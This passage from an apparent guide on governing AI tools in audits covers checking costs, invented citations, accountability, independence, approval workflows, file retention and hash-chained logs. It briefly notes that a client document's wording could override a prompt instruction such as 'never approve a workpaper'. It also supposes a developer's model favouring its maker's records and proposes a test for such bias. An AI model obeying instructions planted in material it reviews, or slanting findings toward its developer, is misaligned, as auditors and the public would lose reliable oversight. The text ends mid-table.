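| Task | No AI | AI, person compares 25 accounts | AI, person compares ten | AI, script compares 25 |
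|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and run the tool | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compare accounts with the log | 150 | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| Write the conclusion | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check and correct the text | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 240 | 245 | 155 | 115 |

If a person compares all 25 accounts with the log, using the AI draft takes five minutes longer than writing the conclusion unaided. Comparing only ten saves 85 minutes, but a random ten would miss the late account 60% of the time. A short script could compare all 25. An assessor using the script could finish in 110 minutes without the AI draft, five fewer than with it, so the time saved in this example comes from the script rather than the language model.

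Other tasks suit AI because their results are quick to check. If a tool reports that a 300-page contract has a termination clause on page 212, the reviewer can confirm it in a minute. Confirming that the contract has no such clause may take as long as reading it. Firms can reduce checking time by having the tool place the source passage beside each claim, or by reusing one tested script on many engagements.

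The FRC mentions the risk that a tool will cost more to develop and run than it returns, but does not address it because the guidance covers only audit quality. It also notes that the efficiency of each precaution may vary a great deal between tools and uses. A slower process can be worthwhile if it improves the work, for example when the tool finds an incident report that the team would have missed. If the tool doesn't improve the work and full checking takes up the time it saved, the firm should give it a smaller job, such as setting up the workpaper's headings, or stop using it for that task.

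Keeping the draft and dropping the checks makes less sense. The department's list of references for the Deloitte report runs to footnote 141. Opening the sources for all 141 footnotes, at five minutes each, would have taken about 12 hours. Nobody has published how much time the team saved by using AI to format the citations, but the refund alone would have paid for those 12 hours many times over.

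### When nobody can verify a claim

A checker may fail to find a real source because it is behind a paywall, has a misspelt title or exists only in someone's files. In different rows of the department's spreadsheet, the checker wrote that they could not find an invented book, that they could not locate it and that it did not exist. The supposed author settled the question by confirming that she had not written it. The checker also marked several interview records "accurate", noting that they were on file and not publicly available. The records may be accurate, but the entries don't show that anyone opened them.

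A reviewer who can't verify a claim should first ask the person who ran the tool where it came from, then look for the original source or another way to establish the same fact. Asking the model for a better citation may produce a source that only appears to support the claim. If the source was invented, the reviewer should check everything else the tool produced for that draft, since the same prompt or missing file may have caused other errors.

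If the search for evidence fails, the reviewer can delete a claim that the conclusion doesn't depend on, such as a sentence about the company's history. If the claim supports the conclusion, the reviewer has to find other evidence or narrow the conclusion. Softening the claim to "the company appears to remove access promptly" doesn't solve the problem, because readers will still take it as a finding.

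Some missing evidence has to count against the control. Under the federal audit manual, a sampled item that can't be tested counts as a deviation. If no record showed when a second sampled leaver's access ended, that account would also be a deviation, and the upper limit on the deviation rate would rise from 14.7% to 19.9%.

If an unverified matter is important enough, the assessor has to tell the users of the report. In a financial audit, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence on a matter that could be material qualifies the opinion, or gives no opinion if the possible effects are also pervasive. The last sentence of the rewritten conclusion is the equivalent for the 40 contractors. The client may dislike it, but readers need to know that nobody has yet established when those 40 people lost their access.

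## Who answers for the conclusion

The original leaver draft missed a late account and left out contractors. If the assessor had issued it, the company, the tool's vendor, the audit firm and the lead assessor would all have contributed to the error. Regulators and professional bodies agree that the lead assessor and the firm answer for the result. They say much less about what the vendor owes, how much checking is enough, and when it is fair to blame a person for a machine's mistake.

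### What each party owes

The lead assessor answers for the conclusion and the evidence behind it. When the FRC published its 2026 guidance, it said that "the human auditor is always accountable", referring to firms and to Responsible Individuals, the people UK firms authorise to sign audit reports. India's regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, takes the same view. Its July 2026 staff paper, *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit*, says that an auditor cannot use technology "to explain away an inappropriate conclusion".

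On each engagement, the lead assessor decides whether to use the tool, what to give it and who checks its output. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) reports that an October practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) advises engagement partners to understand the AI tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure staff use them appropriately.

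The firm is responsible for what a single team can't do, such as testing and monitoring the tool and training people to use it. The firm also sets budgets and deadlines. NFRA warns against letting time saved by technology reduce the time for review and challenge. A firm that cuts its review budget when it buys a drafting tool therefore bears some responsibility for what its reviewers miss.

The vendor's duties come mainly from its contract with the firm. Auditing standards don't apply to vendors, so audit regulators reach them only through the firms that buy their tools. NFRA says these contracts need to cover data protection, intellectual property, documents that explain how the tool works, audit rights and business continuity. It asks for particular attention to tools built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that the firm doesn't control. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025)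 applies the same principles to tools a firm buys and tools it builds, but accepts that a buyer may be unable to get some information that a builder would have.

Courts have not yet settled who pays when an AI tool causes an audit failure. In *AI*, a law firm's commentary, Jones and Highley (2026) think liability is unlikely to shift to the technology provider, and point to contract terms that exclude vendors' liability. Suppose a firm pays £150,000 a year for a tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a false conclusion leads to a £6 million settlement, the firm can recover at most 2.5% from the vendor, even if the tool caused the whole error. A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms.

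The assessed entity answers for its own controls and for the information it gives the assessor. In the UK, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor materially misleading information. An honest misunderstanding about whether a list of "leavers" should include contractors would not be a crime, but the assessor would still have to test whether the list was complete.

In payment card assessments, the PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to get the client's consent before using AI tools with its data. The assessor should declare which tasks the AI will perform, which models it uses, how people check the output, and where the data goes. A client that consents does not accept responsibility for the tool's errors.

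| Party | Answers for | Part in the leaver error |
|---|---|---|
| Lead assessor | The conclusion and its evidence | Accepted a draft that nobody had compared with the log |
| Firm | Approval of the tool, training and time for review | Approved a tool that treated a closed ticket as proof of removal |
| Vendor | Whatever its contract promises | Broke the contract only if it had promised to use the log |
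| Assessed entity | Its controls and the information it supplies | Closed one account late and left 40 people off the list |

### Advice on AI and the rules behind it

Almost everything these bodies have published about AI is advice. The binding standards are general ones on auditing, quality management and ethics, and they apply whatever tool the auditor uses.

In the UK, the binding standards are ISQM (UK) 1 for the firm as a whole and ISA (UK) 220 for quality on each audit. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) bases the responsibility of firms and partners on both. The FRC's March guidance helps firms meet them. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the regulator developed the guidance through a working group with representatives from eight audit firms, mainly for the central teams that build tools and write methodology rather than for the partner who signs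 the report.

NFRA's staff state that their paper is not a policy, standard or recommendation of the Authority, and that it doesn't override the Indian standards. But parts of it read like rules against changing a tool's settings or data source during an engagement without reassessing the effect, and against using locally built scripts on live work without the firm's approval. Ignoring this advice does not in itself break a rule, but an inspector could treat it as a sign that the firm had failed to meet the quality standard behind the advice.

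In the United States, the AICPA sets auditing standards for private companies, but its practice aid on AI is not one of them. RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) likewise describes the institute's earlier questions and answers on audit technology as nonauthoritative. For public companies, the PCAOB's binding supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner responsible for the engagement and its performance. The PCAOB's staff have published observations on generative AI, but these set no requirements.

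The PCI Security Standards Council is more specific about what a tool may do. Its guidelines say that AI should not:

- make final decisions on whether an organisation complies with a requirement, or on the final report;
- interpret complex requirements or assess issues that are nuanced or depend on context;
- authorise the release of findings or final reports;
- perform inspections or on-site evaluations.

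An assessor company can easily show that a person visited the site and released the report. It is harder to show that a person decided on compliance, because the same guidelines let AI suggest wording for the part of the report that states compliance status. If a tool writes "in place" beside a requirement and an assessor accepts it in two seconds, the tool has in effect made the decision. The restriction on complex requirements has a similar weakness. A tool's answers may sound equally confident for every requirement, so a person has to identify the complex ones before the tool starts.

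The council says the lead assessor and the assessor company can expect to bear the consequences if an AI system's output has quality problems. This responsibility ultimately comes from the council's programme guides, which set the terms on which assessors work.

| Body | Advice on AI | Binding texts | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRC | Guidance, March 2026 | ISQM (UK) 1 and ISA (UK) 220 | Firm and engagement partner |
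| NFRA | Staff paper, July 2026 | Indian standards on auditing and quality control | The auditor, a term the paper also uses for the firm |
| AICPA | Practice aid, October 2026 | US standards for private company audits | Firm and engagement partner |
| PCAOB | Staff observations | PCAOB standards, including AS 1201 | Firm and engagement partner |
| PCI Security Standards Council | Guidelines, March 2025 | Programme guides | Assessor company and lead assessor |

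### The accountants' code of ethics

Accountants also have a personal duty that applies to AI output. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that many national bodies adopt or build on. The code requires accountants to determine, before they use a technology's output, whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. Relevant factors include how far the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can. If a firm had tested the leaver tool only on written policies, an accountant who used it to judge removal times would have trouble meeting this requirement.

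The code binds accountants through the bodies that adopt it. ICAEW's own technology revisions came into force on July 1, 2025, according to Kingsley Napley's *Tech-Driven, Ethically Bound* (2025). A member who relies carelessly on a tool could therefore face discipline, even though the FRC's guidance is only advice. IESBA (2026) announced a staff publication in July on how the characteristics of emerging technologies can create or increase ethical threats, and a separate one on AI will follow. Accountants already have the duty, but the board has not yet explained in detail how it applies to AI.

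### Are the existing standards enough?

Those who think the current standards are sufficient argue that an audit needs enough good evidence, whatever tool produced it. NFRA says auditing standards have always been neutral about technology and set no lower standard of evidence for a machine's output. Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, prefers to focus on people. "Our role is not to regulate algorithms," he says in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief*. General standards also last longer, because a rule for tools that answer one prompt at a time would fit badly with an agent that draws and tests its own sample.

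Participants in worldwide discussions held by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) mostly supported this view. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), they considered the main quality standards resilient and human oversight non-negotiable. But they also had practical difficulty deciding whether a tool was fit for purpose, monitoring and documenting it, and supervising work done with it. Some firms certify tools in tiers and have procedures for escalating strange behaviour, but these practices vary significantly, so two firms that follow the same standard can give their clients quite different protection.

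The IAASB acknowledged in its 2024 Technology Position that its standards cannot remain "technology-agnostic", according to ICAEW's *Audit and tech where are we now*. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the IAASB proposed changes to three auditing standards, including a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. These changes would bind auditors once regulators adopted them, but they cover evidence in general and would not create a separate standard for AI.

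The IAASB is also writing four guides on AI tools, but the guides add no requirements. It published the first in November 2026. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the guide on using and overseeing tools during an engagement for April or May 2027, and the one on monitoring tools after deployment for July or August. EY expected to have its agents for gathering evidence and writing workpapers before the end of 2026, so its auditors may be supervising them for months before the guide on overseeing tools appears.

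Others want rules for auditors' own use of AI. DAKSH's *AI in Audit Oversight*, a commentary on India, argues that a regulator can't make up for weak governance of AI inside audits by using AI to supervise auditors. NFRA's staff paper partly addresses this concern, but it is only advice, so firms don't have to follow it.

Firms may also worry that the FRC's inspectors will treat its guidance as rules. The FRC said in its 2025 guidance that it would assess firms only against the standards. But the standards use words such as "appropriate", which inspectors have to interpret. The FRC intends its 2026 guidance to be a foundation for its future work, and Kingsley Napley advises firms to check their practices against the guidance. A firm whose method is sound but differs from the guidance might then have to justify the difference.

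The current standards make clear who is responsible but not how much error is acceptable. None of these bodies says whether a firm may use a tool that wrongly passes eight of 20 failed controls in testing, as Tool A did in an earlier example, or what review would make it safe to use. A single limit for every tool would be arbitrary, because the tolerable rate depends on the rest of the audit. A narrower rule could require the firm to measure the miss rate for each approved use and tell the engagement partner the result. This rule would still apply as the technology changed, and inspectors could check whether the firm had taken both steps.

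### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed a relief valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out. The valve had stuck open, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it. The help desk ticket in the leaver case has the same fault, since it records that an administrator sent a command but not whether the account closed.

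A lead assessor could be in a similar position. The vendor may not disclose how it trained the model, a central team may write the prompts, and the firm may allow 12 minutes to review each draft. If the draft is wrong, the lead assessor's name is still on the report. Always holding a human accountable ensures that somebody answers to the public, but not that this person had the means to find the error. NFRA adds to the pressure by treating excessive reliance on machine output as a possible ethical failure, even though the firm can encourage that reliance by how it presents the tool.

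A lead assessor can refuse to sign a conclusion. Reactor operators have to act during an emergency, but an assessor usually has days or weeks to decide. The assessor can open the system log, repeat the test by hand, narrow the conclusion or decline to give one. NFRA neither requires nor forbids any particular tool, so an auditor who distrusts one can work without it. Someone who signs a conclusion without looking at the evidence has made their own mistake, whoever wrote the draft. Holding signers personally responsible also gives them a reason to check the evidence.

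This reply works well when the assessor has doubts, but many errors in a fluent draft don't raise any. Refusing can also be hard if the report is due tomorrow and the firm has planned the whole engagement around the tool. A junior reviewer may not have the authority to refuse.

Responsibility should therefore depend partly on what each person could have done. Comparing the 25 accounts with the log takes about 150 minutes. If the firm allowed that time and the lead assessor spent 12 minutes, most of the fault lies with the lead assessor. If the firm allowed only 12 minutes, much of it lies with the firm, although the lead assessor still signed without enough evidence and could have asked for more time.

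The FRC's guidance supports some of this division. It says firms may need stricter limits on when and how people use a tool if reviewers may not reliably find its errors, or if an effective review needs particular skills. These limits protect reviewers before anyone signs. City AM notes that the FRC has fined both firms and individuals over failed audits, so it can penalise a firm that gives its partners no realistic chance to check. Elish's objection is hardest to answer for the vendor, which may know most about the tool's weaknesses even though its contract may limit its losses.

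### Insights that threaten independence

Responsibility for a conclusion means little if the auditor has a reason to favour the client. AI tools can create such a reason, because an analysis that helps the auditor may also be useful to the company's managers. In November 2026, the FRC published guidance on sharing AI-derived insights. Wraight (2026) notes in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* that the guidance doesn't ban the use of AI.

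Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the guidance covers both auditors' reports of what a tool has found and access that lets the company generate insights for itself. The FRC considers the risk to independence greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the financial audit. Suppose an audit tool finds that three suppliers share bank accounts with employees. The auditor would normally report this as a result of the audit. But if the finance director asks for the same search every month, it becomes one of the company's controls, and the auditor would have to test their own work the next year.

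The binding text here is the FRC's Ethical Standard, which is again general. Many of its requirements depend on the view of an objective, reasonable and informed third party, and the FRC has published separate guidance on this test, according to The Accountant's *FRC updates the Ethical Standard for Auditors*. Such a person would probably not object to one report about shared bank accounts, but might well object to a monthly service.

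### Using the audited developer's own model

A different problem arises when an auditor uses an AI developer's own model to audit that developer. This could become common once Illinois starts requiring yearly audits of large developers in 2028. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI made all six models whose scores on audit workpapers are listed earlier, and an auditor may want to use one of them to examine the company that made it.

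If an auditor uses a developer's own model to audit that developer, the developer might influence the audit in several ways. It could raise the price, withdraw access or update the model halfway through the work. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer might learn from the prompts which records the auditor finds suspicious. The model might also be biased in favour of its developer's documents, and the auditor can't rule this out by inspecting it. Even an unbiased model could share weaknesses with the system under audit. If the developer uses the same model to monitor its own safety controls, the auditor's copy may well miss the same failures.

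No rule appears to address by name an auditor's use of an AI model made by the company it audits. The closest rule on commercial dealings is in the IESBA code, which says that licensing technology from an audit client doesn't usually threaten independence if the deal is at arm's length and in the normal course of business, although a large or unusual deal might. The US Securities and Exchange Commission restricts business relationships between auditors and their clients, but makes an exception for a firm that is a consumer in the ordinary course of business. These rules let a firm write its workpapers in a word processor made by a company it audits, but they don't deal with how a model can affect the auditor's judgment of the evidence.

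The PCI Security Standards Council bars assessors from relying on an assessed entity's own AI to judge the evidence of compliance. The rule's wording covers tools the entity runs but not a model the assessor licenses from the entity, though the reason for the rule seems to apply to both. NFRA's principles don't mention this arrangement, and the FRC's November guidance is about insights that pass from auditor to client. In Illinois, much may depend on how regulators and courts interpret "independent".

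Under the FRC's third-party test, whether an auditor could use a developer's model to audit that developer would probably depend on the task. An informed outsider might accept the model translating a document or formatting a table, but would have good reason to object if it selected the evidence or drafted the conclusion that the developer had complied with the law.

If the auditor uses a competitor's model instead, the competitor might benefit from a bad result and would receive the developer's confidential records. A model that runs on the auditor's own computers avoids both problems if its maker has no stake in the result, but small models have done worse on compliance work. Under the Illinois law, a developer may also forbid the auditor to remove materials. If the auditor can't bring in their own model, the only one available on site may be the developer's, and it would be safer to do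 the important work without AI.

An auditor who still wants to use the developer's model can test it for favouritism. They could prepare 40 records that each contain a known failure, and have the model check them once under the developer's name and once under an invented company's. If the model finds 36 failures under the invented name and only 24 under the developer's, it is unfit for the audit. Equal scores would be some evidence against favouritism, but the model might recognise the developer's systems without seeing the name. The auditor should also have a person or an unrelated model repeat the most important tests, and disclose in the report which model they used and who made it.

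## Approval, sign-off and locking the file

A lead assessor can answer for a conclusion only if the record shows which version they accepted, on what evidence and when. An AI tool can rewrite a draft in seconds, so a signature given for the third version may end up attached to the fifth. The firm's audit software can prevent this by controlling who may move a draft towards the final file and by logging every move.

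### From draft to locked file

No auditing standard prescribes the six states below, but they fit what the standards require.

| State | Who may move the conclusion there | What must be true first | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The preparer, with or without an AI tool | The scope is settled and the evidence is in the file | The preparer, the tool and its version, and the evidence used |
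| Reviewed | A person who did not prepare the draft | The reviewer has checked it against the original records | The reviewer, the date, the results and any objections |
| Approved | The lead assessor | Every objection has an answer, and the evidence has not changed since the review | The exact text and evidence approved |
| Report issued | The lead assessor, after any independent quality review | The lead assessor has approved every conclusion in the report | The release date and the quality reviewer's approval |
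| File locked | The lead assessor or a timer in the software | The file is complete and the deadline has not passed | The date and a list of the contents |
| Reopened | Someone outside the team, at the team's request | The team has given a specific reason | Who asked, who agreed, and what the team added |

A conclusion can also return to draft. In the leaver example, the reviewer found a late account and 40 missing contractors, then rewrote the conclusion. The reviewer is now the preparer of the new draft, so a different person has to review it. Otherwise, nobody would check the final version of the most heavily corrected conclusions in a file.

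When a team reopens a file, it can add new documents but can't change the existing ones, so the version that supported the report stays as it was.

### Why the tool cannot approve

Approval is a person's statement that they accept the work, and a tool can't be held accountable for that statement. Giving a tool the right to approve is also a practical risk, because some agentic systems connect to a firm's record systems, and an agent that reaches the wrong conclusion could also file it as approved.

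The FRC suggests rules that define which actions a system may perform and when it needs a person's authorisation. These rules belong in the audit software's permissions. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never approve a workpaper", is weaker. The system may lose it when compressing earlier text, or may treat wording in a client's document as a new instruction. If the system's account has no right to approve workpapers, neither failure can result in an approval.

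The tool also needs its own account. If an agent works through a reviewer's open session, its actions will be logged as the reviewer's, and nobody can later tell which of them made a given sign-off. Asking for a password or security key at each approval helps, if the agent can't supply it.

An agentic tool may pause for a person's permission to continue. An auditor who lets it continue after it has drawn a sample may not have examined the sample, so the software should log this permission separately from a review.

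A tool can safely be allowed to send a draft back without waiting for a person, for example when the draft's table and conclusion disagree. This wastes a few minutes if the tool is wrong, whereas a mistaken approval can put a false conclusion in the report.

### Why the preparer cannot approve

The preparer, who runs the tool, chose the list of leavers, the log and the prompt, so they are less likely than someone else to notice that the list leaves out contractors. The software has to check that the preparer and the approver are different people, not just different accounts. Otherwise, someone with both a staff login and an administrator login could prepare a conclusion with one and approve it with the other.

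This separation is difficult for a sole practitioner, who may need to pay an outside assessor to review the most important conclusions. A second AI model can look for errors, but the separation still requires a second person.

For audits of US public companies, the PCAOB's AS 1220 sets the rules for the independent quality review. A reviewer from within the firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position, which rules out an AI tool. Someone who led either of the two previous audits generally can't serve as reviewer, because they would be reviewing the results of their own decisions. The reviewer doesn't take over the engagement partner's decisions.

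The firm may not let the company use the audit report until the quality reviewer has given concurring approval. The quality reviewer must withhold approval on learning of a significant deficiency, such as insufficient evidence or an inappropriate overall conclusion. This review concentrates on the most important matters and may never cover a routine conclusion, such as one about leavers' accounts, so the ordinary reviewer can't count on it to catch what they miss.

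### When the evidence changes

Suppose the engagement partner approves the rewritten leaver conclusion on Friday, and on Tuesday the client sends a corrected export of the system log. The partner accepted a conclusion based on the old log. If the corrected log shows three late accounts instead of one, the upper limit on the deviation rate rises from 14.7% to about 25%, and a figure in the approved text is wrong.

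The software should therefore tie each approval to particular versions of the text and the evidence, and void the approval when either changes. The conclusion then returns to the drafted state until someone has checked the new log. The old approval stays in the log, marked as void, because the partner did give it.

This rule can create a lot of work. If a conclusion depends on ten files, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing before the report's release, the probability of losing the approval is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Many of those changes will be trivial, such as a corrected heading. Partners who must approve the same text again every week will probably start doing so without reading it.

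Showing people exactly what changed would reduce the burden. A reviewer who sees that the client altered only a heading can record this as the reason and quickly restore the approval chain. If the client changed one leaving time, the reviewer needs to recheck that person's account and the conclusion, but can usually keep the other 24 comparisons. An AI tool could describe the differences, though ordinary software can list them more reliably.

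Updating the model doesn't by itself void an approval, because the conclusion rests on the evidence rather than on the tool. But the firm may have to recertify the tool before using it again.

### Deadlines and retention

PCAOB's *AS 1215* sets the rules for the audit file in audits of US public companies. Before the report release date, when the auditor permits the company to use the report, the team must have completed all necessary procedures and obtained sufficient evidence. The engagement partner and the other supervisors must also have finished their reviews. The team then has at most 14 days to assemble the final file. Reviewers can't use that time to review workpapers that nobody had read, because it is only for putting documents in order.

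The limit for assembling final audit documentation used to be 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). The change was intended partly to reduce the opportunity for improper alteration, according to Bramwell in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*. Electronic workpapers also take less time to assemble than paper ones.

For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies and other issuers in 2024, the 14-day limit applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For all other registered firms, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. A small firm with a calendar-year client will therefore first meet the limit when it finishes the 2026 audit in early 2027.

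Many other countries base their rules on ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation. National law can add stricter requirements.

| | AS 1215 | ISA 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to assemble the file | 14 days from the report's release | Ordinarily no more than 60 days from the report's date |
| Retention | Seven years from the report's release, or longer if the law requires | Ordinarily at least five years from the report's date |
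| Deletion after assembly | Not allowed | Not allowed before the retention period ends |
| Later additions | The date, the name of the person who prepared them, and the reason | The date, the reasons, and who made and reviewed them |

For a report dated and released on February 27, 2026, a large firm had until March 13 to assemble the final audit file under AS 1215. A smaller firm still working under the old limit had until April 13, and ISA 230 would ordinarily have allowed until April 28.

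The PCAOB's amendments to AS 1215, which take effect on December 15, 2026, change only two paragraphs. One covers doubts that arise after the team has assembled the file, and the other matters that a firm may document centrally. The 14-day limit and the seven-year retention period stay the same. The Federal Register (2025) lists these changes in the same package as amendments to AS 1220 and the new quality control standard, QC 1000.

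QC 1000 sets a different retention period for records of the firm's quality control system. The PCAOB shortened it from seven years to five in September 2026, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments on November 2, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. This could cause a problem when an audit file refers to a central record of how the firm tested an AI tool. If the firm treats that record as quality control documentation and deletes it after five years, the audit file will refer to a missing record for the last two years it is kept. A firm can avoid this by keeping the tool's records for as long as it keeps any file that refers to them.

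Internal audits and payment card assessments follow their own professional or programme rules, not AS 1215 or ISA 230. An internal audit team still has good reason to adopt the same practices, since managers may dispute a finding years after the people who wrote it have left.

### Adding to a locked file

In April, an inspector asks how the team knew that only one of the 25 leavers' accounts was closed late. The file contains the conclusion but no comparison with the log. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must determine whether the team did enough work and obtained enough evidence and, if it did, must be able to demonstrate that. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't sufficient alone. If the manager says she remembers comparing the accounts with the log, the auditor still needs evidence such as an output file with a February 19 date from the firm's server.

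The team could then add that file, recording the April date, the preparer's name and the reason for the addition. If nothing shows that anyone made the comparison before the report's release, the problem is more serious than a missing document, and the auditor has to follow AS 2901, which covers deficiencies found after the report. A new comparison in April could show that the conclusion was correct, but not that the team had evidence for it in February.

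The accuracy of these dates matters more now that a language model can write a workpaper in April that looks as if it was written in February. People have also falsified records without such help. In 2021, the PCAOB censured Deloitte's Canadian firm and fined it $350,000 over sign-offs that staff had backdated in the electronic workpapers by changing the date settings on their computers. Taking the time from a central server that audit staff can't adjust would block this method.

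In the UK, a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million in 2022 after staff gave the FRC's inspectors false or misleading documents about the audits of Regenersis and Carillion, a construction company that collapsed. The documents included meeting minutes that staff created during the inspection and presented as records from the time of the Carillion audit. A log of the locked file would have shown that the minutes were not in it. But a log covers only what passes through the system, so an inspector who accepts documents by email has to ask when each one entered the file.

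### What to record about AI use

AS 1215 doesn't mention AI, but its general requirements apply to work done with AI. The file must show who performed the work, when they completed it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement must be able to understand the procedures, results, evidence and conclusions from the file. For the leaver test, the file must also identify the 25 people in the sample, so a note that the tool tested a random selection is not enough.

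The FRC's 2025 guidance is more specific about which records belong on the engagement file and which the firm can keep centrally. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the tool's documentation the FRC expects the firm to keep centrally. A tool that one team has adapted for one client needs more documentation on the engagement file.

| Record | Leaver example | Where the FRC would keep it |
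|---|---|---|
| Design, testing and training | How the tool reads logs, and its results on test cases | Centrally |
| Approved and retired versions | The dates on which the firm allowed version 3.4 | Centrally |
| Tool and model version used | Version 3.4 and the model behind it | On the file, unless the software blocks every version except the latest approved one |
| Approval for use | Permission to use the tool on this engagement | On the file, or centrally if the approval covers every engagement |
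| Suitability | Why the team considered the list and the log complete and accurate | On the file |
| Settings, prompts and inputs | The prompt, the list of 300 leavers, the tickets and the log | On the file |
| Use of the output | How the draft contributed to the final conclusion | On the file |

If a supplier updates its tool continuously without giving version numbers, the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. The team should also record the date and time of each run, which may later be the only way to work out which model it used.

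The FRC's list doesn't separately include the draft, a person's changes to it or the reasons for those changes. A firm would do well to keep all three when the draft supports an important conclusion. A model may answer the same prompt differently a second time, so a saved prompt can't be relied on to reproduce the draft. The changes also show what the reviewer contributed. In the leaver case, the change from "effective for all leavers" to the final wording, with a note about the late account and the contractors, is good evidence that someone opened the records.

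The contract-selection tool in the FRC's 2026 guidance shows how short the record on the audit file can be. The auditor documents that they used the tool, why it met the criteria for use, which contracts it selected, the signs of risk in each, and the testing that followed. The tool's design and test results stay in the central records.

Recording reasons matters more when the audit team goes beyond the tool's output. In an example from the FRC's 2025 guidance, a tool flags accounting entries because their values are unusual for their descriptions. The team finds that the values are correct. It then suspects that similar entries the tool did not flag may be the risky ones, and finds that these have the wrong descriptions but record genuine transactions. The team documents why it concluded that none was fraudulent and why the problem with descriptions went no further. If the file contained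 only the tool's list, it would omit the most important part of this work.

### When less documentation is enough

The FRC's guidance separates tools that perform audit procedures from those that don't, such as tools that write first drafts of workpapers. The file may not need to mention these if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing about them. The FRC also accepts lighter documentation when someone has checked all of a research tool's output against the cited sources. It is concerned that too much documentation takes time away from work that would do more for the audit.

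This is reasonable for a tool that only improves the wording of a finished conclusion. It doesn't suit the leaver tool, which compared the accounts with the evidence as well as writing the text. What a tool does with the evidence is a better guide to its classification than its name. A firm that classified the leaver tool as a drafting tool could leave out the prompt and the version, and would struggle to find the affected files if the tool later proved faulty.

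When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC leaves it to professional judgement whether to document each run or only the last. Suppose the tool's output rated the control ineffective in the first two runs because of the late account, but effective in the third, after the team changed the prompt. Keeping only the third would hide the conflicting results. For audits under PCAOB standards, the file must include information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant finding or issue. If the late account met that test, it would have to be in the file whether or not the team kept the earlier drafts. Under the same standard, a team member who disagrees with a final conclusion on a significant matter should document the disagreement, and that record stays in the file even if a partner approves the conclusion.

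### A sample log

The log below follows the leaver conclusion. The names and versions are invented.

| Date and time, 2026 | Account | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 17, 09:12 | Drafting tool, run by M. Ortiz | Version 1 drafted | Tool 3.4, model 2.1, prompt L-07; list of 300 leavers, 25 tickets, log export A |
| Feb 18, 11:40 | T. Reed, reviewer | Version 1 returned | One account closed three days late; 40 contractors missing from the list |
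| Feb 18, 15:05 | T. Reed | Version 2 drafted | Claim of effectiveness removed; contractors reported as untested |
| Feb 19, 16:20 | A. Cole, manager | Version 2 reviewed | All 25 accounts compared with log export A |
| Feb 20, 10:30 | L. Fox, engagement partner | Version 2 approved | Text and evidence as reviewed on Feb 19 |
| Feb 24, 09:02 | Audit software | Approval voided | Client replaced export A with export B |
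| Feb 25, 14:10 | A. Cole | Version 2 reviewed | All 25 accounts compared with export B; same result |
| Feb 26, 09:45 | L. Fox | Version 2 approved | Text and evidence as reviewed on Feb 25 |
| Feb 27, 13:00 | J. Mensah, quality reviewer | Concurring approval given | No significant deficiency identified |
| Feb 27, 16:00 | L. Fox | Report issued | Report released to the company |
| Mar 12, 12:00 | L. Fox | File locked | Day 13 of 14 |
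| Apr 20, 10:15 | A. Cole, with the quality department's permission | File reopened; document added | Output of the Feb 19 comparison, left out by mistake |

The log refers to the evidence but doesn't need to contain it, so payroll details and client contracts can stay in the file under tighter access controls while more people can see the log. Exceptions should also be recorded in the log. For example, if the firm lets a team use a tool whose retest is overdue, someone should record who allowed it, why and until when. Even with such a waiver, the team still needs evidence to support each conclusion.

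### What chained hashes can reveal

An administrator with database access might change "Feb 25" to "Feb 19" without leaving an obvious trace. Chained hashes make such a change detectable. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a text or file of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a strong method, changing even one character gives a different hash.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small program that links log entries in this way. They designed it for organisations that develop or deploy language models, but an audit file can use the same method. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

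*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the content of entry *i*, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the previous hash, and *H* is the method of calculation. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

In a toy version, each entry has a number, and its hash is the last three digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous hash. The starting value is 0. Someone then changes the second entry from 95 to 96.

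| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 95 | 979 | 980 |
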